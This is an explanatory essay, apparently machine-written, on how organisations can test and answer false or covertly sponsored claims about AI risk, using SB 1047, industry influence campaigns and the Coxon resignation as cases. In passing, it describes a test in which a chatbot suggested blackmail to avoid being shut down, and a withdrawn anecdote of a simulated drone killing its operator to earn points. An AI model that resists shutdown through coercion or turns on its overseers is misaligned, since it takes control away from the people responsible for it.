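# Answering false campaigns about AI risk: when an organisation should rebut in public and when neutrality argues for silence

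## False claims about AI risk and the organisations that might answer them

AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control. Legislators, companies, scientists and campaigners argue about how likely such harm is and what to do about it, and some of what they tell the public is false. An organisation that works on the subject can publish a correction, but it may then spread the claim to people who had not heard it and appear to take a side in a political fight. If it stays quiet, people may base a decision on the false claim.

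The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, faced this choice in September 2024. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models follow a written safety protocol, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had organised a letter against the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the letter warned that the bill could put developers in jail merely because they had not foreseen how somebody would misuse their software. That was wrong, because although earlier versions of the bill put safety documents under penalty of perjury, a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating as true something they know to be false.

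Three days before Newsom's deadline to sign or veto the bill, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) corrected the jail claim and examined three other disputed claims, judging part of one ambiguous. Newsom vetoed the bill two days later, but the veto does not show whether the commentary reached him. The correction of the jail claim came late, because the legislature had already replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability, and Brookings thought misconceptions had helped bring about some of the bill's amendments. Brookings asked Newsom to judge the bill by its text and did not tell him to sign it. But all the claims it examined came from the bill's opponents, who could easily take the commentary as an argument for the bill.

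### Terms

By AI risk, people typically mean harms like those SB 1047 addressed, such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does more than $500 million of damage. Evidence about such harms arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by independent experts, calls the result an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. The slow arrival of evidence also means that much of what people assert about AI risk is open to dispute without being false. Confident forecasts that disaster will or will not come may be unwise, but nobody can yet refute them.

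Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many domains. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) cites a survey that had counted 45, including one at Pinker's own university. Pinker may well have been sincere, but his claim was still misinformation under this definition.

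Disinformation is a false or misleading claim that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Intent is hard to prove, and the clearest example comes from outside AI. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, a court held that nine tobacco companies and two trade organisations had conspired to deceive the public about smoking and cancer. Claims that exaggerate a danger can also be disinformation. Baum expected most disinformation to come from industry, but he allowed that "concerned citizens" might also spread falsehoods to influence the debate.

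An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets, accounts run by people posing as somebody else. For a year they had generally sided with the chipmaker Nvidia in the American debate over selling AI chips to China. Nvidia said that it had tried to find the source and failed. The network is an influence operation because it hides who runs it, even though some of its posts, such as one signed by an invented nurse's aide, may be accurate.

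In a public rebuttal, an organisation names a claim, says it is false and gives the evidence. In January 2026, conservative influencers wrote that Democrats were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress block exports of advanced chips. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* replied that a Republican had introduced the bill and that all its cosponsors were Republicans. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that publishes Model Republic, added a notice that it took no position on the Act.

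### Who might answer, and what they could lose

An intergovernmental scientific panel has the least freedom to rebut false claims. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) call for the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. An annual report is poorly suited to answering a claim that will matter next week, and a thematic brief on one party's talking points would be hard to present as non-prescriptive. Yet the United Nations also says the panel's 40 members can help tell hype from reality, which sounds like an invitation to correct false claims.

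Such a panel risks losing governments' trust that it stays out of their disputes. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such institutions "lose authority and wither" when the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy fails. Critics were challenging the panel's impartiality within three months of its preliminary report in July 2026. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's apparently neutral definition of AI was political because it left out the people who build the systems. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.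 A rebuttal during a treaty negotiation could start a worse dispute than either of these.

Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, need developers to give them access to those models. Baum warned that criticising people who may be building superintelligence (AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects) could make them less receptive to efforts to make their work safer. He added that it could also make them more receptive, depending on their personalities, and he had no data either way. An evaluator will probably weigh even a small chance of exclusion heavily, because it has little to report without access.

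Charities, including research institutes such as Brookings, depend on donations and on the willingness of officials from every party to listen to them. They have more freedom than a UN panel, and they protect it with notices such as the Midas Project's, or the statement under Brookings publications that the views are their authors' alone. Such notices may do little to persuade a hostile reader.

An AI company knows its own systems better than any outsider, but it has an obvious interest in what people believe about them. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published in the left-leaning outlet Raw Story, reported that Republicans were dismissing apocalyptic warnings about AI as a money grab and deeply distrusted the largest AI companies. People who see the warnings as salesmanship will probably see a company's correction the same way. A correction may also draw new attention to the company's own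 part in the dispute.

Campaign groups have declared their aims, so they have no policy neutrality to protect. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported that in July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to raise support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Such a group can answer a false claim within the hour, but the audience it is paying to reach may hear the answer as more advocacy, and a single factual error could discredit the rest of its case.

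### Baum's two papers of 2018

Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, brought the problem into the AI literature with two papers in the journal *Information*. He told supporters in the institute's *October Newsletter* that the papers covered a problem and a set of solutions.

In the 1950s tobacco companies began to sow doubt about the link between smoking and cancer. They only had to make the science look unsettled, because legislators hesitate to regulate a risk that experts seem to dispute. Fossil-fuel and chemical companies later used the same method. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum asked whether AI companies would do so too. In 2018 he found only hints of it, but he thought such a campaign could be very effective, partly because uncertainty about a future technology is so hard to resolve.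 He expected more of it if regulation became a serious prospect.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The tobacco parallel is loose in one respect, because the cigarette makers acted together, while many of these campaigns attacked two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as "woke".

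Baum's second paper, on countermeasures, puts prevention first, because people go on using information that they have themselves acknowledged to be false. He proposed five ways to stop a claim before it takes hold:

- Educate prominent voices. Climate scientists had done this with television weather forecasters, whose expertise is close to climate science without being the same thing. Baum saw a similar gap in AI researchers who do not specialise in superintelligence.
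- Impose reputational costs. The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler sent a random group of US state legislators letters about the harm that a bad fact-check could do them, and those legislators became significantly less likely to make false statements.
- Mobilise against institutions that spread misinformation. Baum's model was the successful protest by Google employees against the company's part in Project Maven, a military AI programme.
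- Steer the media towards real open questions, such as how far governments should regulate, so that journalists who want two sides need not stage a debate over a settled fact.
- Establish legal requirements. Baum doubted this one himself. The Philip Morris case began in 1999, after decades of deception, and the ruling became secure only in 2009.

He offered four remedies for claims that have already spread. Experts can build a consensus and publicise it; in climate research, messages about the scientific consensus raised belief across the political spectrum. Speakers can address the motives that make a falsehood attractive. For example, they can tell AI researchers who fear for their funding that their work is valuable before explaining why it may also be dangerous. They can also warn people in advance, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking, although this works best on people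 who have not yet heard the claim and so does not fit well among remedies for claims that have already spread. Or they can explain in detail why the claim is wrong, what is true and why. That last method has the best record in science teaching, but it needs the kind of attention students give in a classroom, which is hard to get on social media.

Baum called the preventive ideas the more speculative ones because few researchers had studied prevention. Nearly all his evidence came from climate, health and education, and none came from tests on claims about AI. Little of the list is public rebuttal. Detailed explanation counts as rebuttal, and reputational punishment often does too, but an organisation could do most of the rest without naming the false claim in public.

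He cautioned that critics should be selective about attacking people's reputations, because a professional contrarian may enjoy the attention. They should also generally avoid simply saying "X is false", especially to a distracted audience, because of a reported "backfire effect" in which a denial strengthens the belief. But he gave no rule for when to stay silent, and he hardly distinguished between one speaker and another. For example, he suggested spreading the message that Pinker "is unenlightened about AI", which a campaign group could do but a UN panel could not.

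Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, took up both lists and made avoiding polarising associations a separate item, which Baum had included in his advice on motives. Baum had written about false claims, but Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the lists to scepticism about AI risk in general and urged colleagues to call out "AI risk denialism" explicitly. He granted that doubt about future superintelligence deserves the milder name of scepticism, since no such system exists to test, and he declared his own interest as a safety researcher. Still, widening the target in this way would be a mistake for any organisation that wants people to trust it as a source. It would end up rebutting opinions that it cannot show to be false, and it would struggle to explain why it treated exaggerated warnings more gently.

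### The questions in order

The missing rule has to answer five questions. Their order matters because a clear answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the claim false? Small differences of wording decide this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the proposed regulator could mean jail for perjury. If "misrepresenting" means lying, that is a fair reading of the early bill. Y Combinator's version, in which a mere failure of foresight led to jail, was not.
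2. Does it matter? Plenty of false claims about AI will never change a vote, a treaty position or a company's safety commitment.
3. Will an answer help? It has to reach the people who decide while they can still act on it, and they have to believe it.
4. Will the answer spread the claim? A claim that few people have met may owe most of its eventual audience to those who deny it.
5. What will the answer cost in neutrality? Here the same text can be cheap for a campaign group and ruinous for a scientific panel.

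## Testing a campaign: is the claim false, and is the sponsor hidden?

An organisation that wants to answer a campaign needs to test separately whether the claim is false and whether the sponsor is hidden, because either can be true without the other. The falsity test compares what the campaign tells people with the evidence. The sponsor test compares who appears to be speaking with who is paying or in control. An organisation may be tempted to run only one test, because people who discover a secret sponsor easily assume that the message is a lie, and people who find the message accurate may stop asking who paid for it.

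Each combination of results calls for a different answer, if the organisation answers at all.

| | Open sponsor | Hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | Correct the claim. Example: Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Correct the claim and expose the sponsor. Example: Acutus, an "independent" news site with an invented reporter |
| Claim is not shown to be false | Argue openly. Example: Andreessen Horowitz's warning that a perjury clause would frighten developers | Expose the sponsor and leave the claim alone. Example: paid videos about the danger of Chinese AI |

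The lower row includes true claims as well as forecasts and opinions that nobody can refute. An organisation that calls any of these false merely because the sponsor hid is itself spreading misinformation. Exposing a sponsor who never hid is a smaller mistake, but it tells the audience nothing new and looks like a way of avoiding the argument.

### The falsity test

The test has three steps.

1. Isolate one sentence that somebody could check, and keep its exact words. Some critics of SB 1047 called the bill "authoritarian", which nobody can look up. Whether it would jail developers for a failure of foresight is something a reader can look up.
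2. Find the primary document, such as the bill, the research paper or the transcript. The posts that credited Democrats with the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, fail against the list of the bill's sponsors. The document must also be the version that existed when the speaker made the claim. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August 2024 alone.
3. Sort the claim into one of five classes:
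   - A false claim contradicts the document, or a fact that competent people accept.
   - A misleading claim leaves an ordinary reader believing something false, although its author could defend every word.
   - A partly true claim joins an accurate statement to an inaccurate one, so the checker has to split it and sort the parts.
   - A disputed claim divides experts who have seen the same evidence.
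   - A value judgement concerns what people should want or put up with, such as how much economic growth to give up for a lower chance of catastrophe.

An organisation can rebut a false claim, a misleading one, or the false part of a partly true one. It can also give its opinion on disputed claims and value judgements, but it should not present that opinion as a correction.

In a 2018 paper on countermeasures, Baum distinguishes claims already known to be false, such as Pinker's about artificial general intelligence, from claims that may prove false later. Forecasts that AI will never escape human control, or that it will kill everyone by 2030, may turn out to be wrong, but an organisation cannot rebut either today.

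### Claims about SB 1047

The sponsors of the 2024 campaign against SB 1047 acted openly. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz launched a website called stopsb1047.com, and Y Combinator publicly organised a letter from start-ups. The sponsors are therefore easy to identify, and most of the work is checking whether each claim is false.

Several opponents of the bill objected that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings compared this claim with the version of the bill that was current when a group of Caltech researchers raised the objection. That version required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The claim was false, and readers could check it against the bill without knowing anything about AI.

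The jail claim came in several wordings. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called Y Combinator's version "categorically false" in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and he was right about that wording. He also called Andreessen Horowitz's warning of "criminal liability" misleading, but the firm had a better case.

Andreessen Horowitz set out that case a month later in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. It then quoted the clause in question, which required a company to describe "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that its model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that its own precautions would fail. The firm argued that officers, who would have to swear to these estimates, might be prosecuted if they left out some remote danger, and that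 fear of prosecution would discourage people from building models at all. Brookings noted a similar worry about an ambitious prosecutor, but added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them. How far the clause would have frightened developers is disputed, so the sensible reply to Andreessen Horowitz was a counter-argument.

The trade group Chamber of Progress used a third wording in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In its scenario, an attacker uses an AI model to write a harmless-looking email as part of an attack on a plant, and the model's developers "might be investigated for perjury". Nobody can rule out such an investigation, but the sentence by itself is misleading because most readers would infer that the attacker's misuse could make the developer guilty.

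Both sides overstated their case on start-ups. Brookings thought the most widespread misrepresentation might be that the bill applied directly to small businesses, start-ups and academics, when it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt by further training (fine-tuning). Wiener went further and wrote that start-ups were not covered. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups it had funded had raised well over $100 million for training, so a few start-ups might well have been large enough. The firm also wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever it cost, which Brookings called a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. But the firm was writing on 2 August about a text that set the threshold for fine-tuned models by computing power. A fair checker would not judge its letter by the text that both houses passed at the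 end of the month, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which did not yet exist.

Wiener also called a claim false when it was only disputed. Y Combinator had written that companies outside California would escape the bill, which would give AI firms a reason to leave. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The two sides disagreed about how a court would apply the same text. The suggestion that companies would leave was a forecast.

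The hardest case concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down a model that they have already given away. Wiener called such claims false and pointed to an amendment of 20 June. Brookings judged the amendment ambiguous, because it limited the shutdown duty for copies and derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but set no such limit for "a covered model". The legislature later added the missing words, which suggests that Li had found a real gap in the drafting. Wiener knew the bill well as its author, but he also wanted it to pass, and an organisation that had copied his list of false claims into its own rebuttal would have had to withdraw an item.

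### The network around Leading the Future

To test whether the sponsor is hidden, the checker first asks what an ordinary member of the audience would assume about the speaker, then looks for whoever is paying or in control. The checker records the evidence for each link between the speaker and the sponsor, along with what the accused people reply. There are often several links, and an accusation is only as well supported as the link with the weakest evidence among those it relies on.

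Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but Leading the Future's offshoot, Build American AI, is a non-profit that does not have to. Leading the Future had raised $100 million when it announced the offshoot, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. The heads of Leading the Future told Axios that they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". Build American AI is therefore open about its existence and aims, and hides only its donors.

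Its videos went further. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is a critic of the industry, summarised a report that the journalist Taylor Lorenz published in WIRED in May 2026. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that would spread Build American AI's message about China. One agency made an offer to Lorenz, who specialises in reporting on such payments. A staff member at one agency said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. That message is not false, and many people believe it without being paid to. But viewers would probably give a video less weight if they knew its maker had been offered money for it, so the right response is to tell them about the payment and leave the argument about China to others.

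Acutus is a news site that promises "independent reporting" and "expert-sourced journalism". In February 2026 one of its reporters, Michael Chen, emailed PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, to ask for a comment for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that Model Republic later found that Chen did not exist. Only three of the site's 94 articles appeared to have a human author, and internal records that Acutus had left public mentioned a "reporter agent" and an "AI interviewer". More than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, for clients that seemed to include drug makers, the cryptocurrency lobby and opponents of AI regulation.

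Acutus's claim to be independent journalism fails the falsity test, because the site has an invented reporter and hidden clients. Anyone can point this out without judging what the site says about AI policy.

It is harder to establish who was behind the site. Obsolete reported that Build American AI had paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future answered that it had not known of the platform, that an outside vendor had used it without permission, and that it had dismissed the vendor. It thus confirmed a connection but denied responsibility for it. PauseAI went further and wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead to OpenAI, but later in the same article it wrote "if OpenAI is behind Acutus".

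OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Obsolete collected evidence of ties between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped to set the group up, though he said he was not involved in running it. The director of Build American AI once referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and the company denied that too. This evidence makes it reasonable to doubt that OpenAI and the super PAC are as separate as OpenAI maintains, but it does not show that OpenAI ordered or paid for any article on Acutus. An organisation could therefore defend the claim that "a contractor for a group tied to OpenAI's president used an invented reporter", but it could not answer a denial if it claimed that "OpenAI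 smeared its critics".

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of Model Republic also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that posed as enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one of those people. John Doomer claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the connection holds, somebody on the industry's side was inventing an extremist for the other side. Rebutting John Doomer's forecast would then be a mistake, because it would treat him as a real voice in the debate and help make his supposed allies look dangerous. In a case like this, an organisation has to check for a hidden sponsor before it considers whether the claim is false.

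The Tech Oversight Project's headline, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, went further than its evidence supported. The article said the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, which is a weaker claim than saying the super PAC funded them. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and campaigners usually write headlines this way, but a more cautious organisation should not repeat them.

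These reports are also not independent of one another. Obsolete, PauseAI and the Tech Oversight Project all rely on Johnston, Lorenz or both, so their reports mainly reflect the work of two investigators. WIRED's editors vouch for part of that work, and Leading the Future's statement supports another part. The only evidence so far about the two X accounts is the investigators' word.

The same test applies to groups that want limits on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays YouTube creators, and that the Future of Life Institute, an American one, had funded 30 projects for content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. One paid collaboration brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, about 200 times what all the videos on its own channel had received in two years. Both groups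 discussed this openly with a newspaper, which is better than what Acutus did, but each video passes the test only if its viewers could see who had paid.

Humans First has also drawn suspicion. The group organised a letter from more than 60 Trump loyalists in favour of government approval for powerful new models. People involved in starting it belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has supplied much of the money for work on AI risk. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", meaning a paid campaign presented as a popular one. An unexpected founder is a reason to look for hidden control but does not prove it, and the same standard applies to OpenAI and Acutus.

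### The Coxon dispute

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days more than 100 million people had seen the post. Critics soon called the alarm a "psyop", or psychological operation, meaning that somebody had staged it to manipulate the public. That charge combines several claims, some better supported than others.

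Hardly any evidence supports the claim that Coxon did not mean what he wrote. Even Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thinks the affair was orchestrated, granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt" (Goertzel, 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). Coxon also does not seem to have had a financial motive. He told Axios that he would not profit if Anthropic's value rose because he had left before his shares vested (Pearl, 2026, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*).

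Another claim, that the publicity was planned, is largely true. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert also suspected that Coxon had asked advocacy groups for help in advance, which he considered normal practice. He described the affair as "opportunistic media coordination" and not a mass political campaign. Goertzel reported that Coxon had been a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021. Coxon had also apparently received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, although Goertzel himself called the exact sum "online gossip". This background contradicts the picture of a programmer who became frightened of his own work.

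The most damaging report came from the news outlet Pirate Wires on 24 September. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted its summary on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The summary said that Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation. According to unnamed sources, however, his interviews were being booked by DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates of AI safety. One source added that DEY. had booked another well-known advocate in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If this is accurate, the denial was false, unless Coxon made it before the firm took him on. An organisation that shares his worries ought to say so as plainly as it would about Leading the Future. But the summary gives no evidence that anyone paid Coxon to resign or told him what to think.

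The size of an audience is weak evidence for or against manipulation, though some critics treated it as a sign of manipulation here. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the episode with a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. By 2026 most Americans had turned against new data centres, so the public was more receptive to a warning about AI. He also described research on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can begin by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Obsolete replied to the conspiracy theorists that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image.

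The psyop charge is therefore partly true. There was planning, and there may have been a false denial about who helped. But there is little evidence that the alarm was fake, which is the part of the charge that would matter most to a legislator.

Coxon's own sentence should go through the same test. The idea that AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a forecast that nobody can refute yet. The beliefs of AI developers are easier to check. Lichtenberg reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lambert agreed that many employees of the leading laboratories held similar views, but was not sure that they were a majority. So "the people building AI" is too broad, and "a substantial group of the people building AI" would have been accurate.

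For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Every line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a psyop fitted the accusers as well as it fitted their targets.

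Johnston works for a critic of the industry, and his evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so his figures show that people with ties to the industry took part, but not how much of the backlash they produced. One would also expect a simultaneous spike after a huge news story, whether or not anybody coordinated it. To his credit, Johnston reported that some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry, and that a few on the left dismissed fears about AI as hype. Most of the institutions he named were posting under their own names. This was mostly an open campaign by the standard that clears Coxon of being a puppet, so the fitting reply is to correct its false claims and argue with the rest.

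An earlier version of the charge combined a true fact about money with a doubtful claim about its effects. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Philadelphia Inquirer confirmed that wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk. But it also cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If the donors had created the distrust, we would expect people to rank extinction, the donors' main concern, first.

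### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some disputed claims become testable. For years critics have argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. Serious people, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature*, hold this view openly. An organisation that called it misinformation in 2023 would have been wrong, because nobody had measured the effect.

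In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. On this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies and legislators towards future problems, and these effects crowd out attention to present harms. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had increased both the investment and the worry. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute,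 which warns about extinction, so critics may discount the verdict, though they can still use the method.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim. In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, they reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

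Given this experiment, the unqualified claim that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms goes against the best available evidence, and an organisation can reasonably say so. But the experiment measured what ordinary people worried about shortly after reading a few headlines, not how legislators spend their time or donors their money. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, made a different version of the argument when she told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money pouring into the opposing camps had polarised policymakers over AI safety just when the effects of AI on civil rights needed more attention. Her claim is still disputed, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiment does not refute it, because it did not study policymakers.

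### False claims that exaggerate the risk

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said operators had trained it to destroy missile sites, giving it points for each one. In his account, when a human operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to send it orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which ran the conference, published a summary, and within days the story had spread around the world. Some headlines left out that it was a simulation.

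The Air Force denied having run such a simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The claim that an Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation can be checked, and both the speaker and the institution withdrew it. Nobody had hidden a sponsor, so correcting the claim was enough. Hamilton's remark about plausibility is different, because researchers disagree about how readily a trained system would turn on the people who can stop it. Many people who repeated the story believed that a system would do so, which probably made them slow to check. But whether the general worry is justified has no bearing on whether the event happened. An organisation is not applying the falsity test if it corrects Y Combinator's jail claim but lets the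 drone story pass because it helps the cause.

Most exaggeration is less clear-cut than this. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told fellow creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then found another detail deep in the research paper, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and got 10 million views. The paper gave him some basis for the word, but the title would still be misleading if it left viewers thinking that a chatbot had tried to kill a real person, because it all happened in a test scenario. A checker would have to watch the video to see how soon and how clearly Spartz explains this.

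### The Lancet letter of February 2020

An organisation can also go wrong by declaring an open question closed. A well-known example is a letter by 27 scientists that the medical journal *The Lancet* published on 19 February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Writing in support of colleagues in China, they condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and said that scientists from several countries had overwhelmingly concluded that the virus came from wildlife.

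The letter bundled several claims together. One was a rumour that China had built the virus as a weapon, and the genetic evidence already counted heavily against that. Another was that researchers in Wuhan had collected a natural virus and accidentally let it escape. Genetic evidence of a wild ancestor could not rule this out, because such a virus would have had a wild ancestor too. If the letter had rebutted only the weapon story, it would probably have held up well. Instead, many readers thought it also rebutted a laboratory accident, and for about a year people who raised that possibility risked being treated as cranks.

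The letter also fails the sponsor test. Its signatories declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised it, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most under suspicion. Emails that a campaign group later obtained showed he had not wanted the letter to be identifiable with any one organisation. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum with a much fuller account of his interests. A month earlier, 18 other scientists had written in *Science* that both a natural spillover and a laboratory accident remained viable explanations.

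The signatories may still be right about the origin. In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spillover, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. The signatories could have defended the same conclusion in 2020. Because they claimed more, people who distrusted scientists could later point to a case in which a prestigious journal had called a hypothesis that was still open a conspiracy theory, and in which the man behind the statement had not declared his stake in the answer.

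## How false claims damage cooperation

A false claim matters strategically if it can change a decision that cooperation on AI risk depends on, such as a legislator's vote, a government's position on a treaty or a company's safety commitment. The size of its audience is a poor guide to this, because a false briefing that persuades one head of government can end a negotiation, while a rumour that reaches 50 million people with no say in the decision may change nothing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

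### An assurance game between two powers

Suppose two countries lead the world in AI. Each must choose between racing and restraint, which means holding back its most dangerous systems until it can make them safe. Each chooses before learning the other's choice. The table gives the value of each result to one country, and the same table applies to the other.

| | The other power restrains | The other power races |
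|---|---|---|
| This power restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This power races | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best if both hold back, and worst if it holds back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to hold back but only if it is sure enough that the other will too.

To find out how sure, let p be the probability this power assigns to the other power restraining. Restraint brings 4 if the other restrains and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing brings 3 if the other restrains and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

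Suppose this power puts p at 0.75. Restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it restrains. Then a false report that the other side is secretly training a forbidden model lowers its estimate to 0.60. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races, even though it still thinks the other side will probably restrain. The same fall of 0.15 would not have changed its choice from a starting point of 0.95, because the estimate would have stayed above 2/3, or from 0.50, because it would already have been racing.

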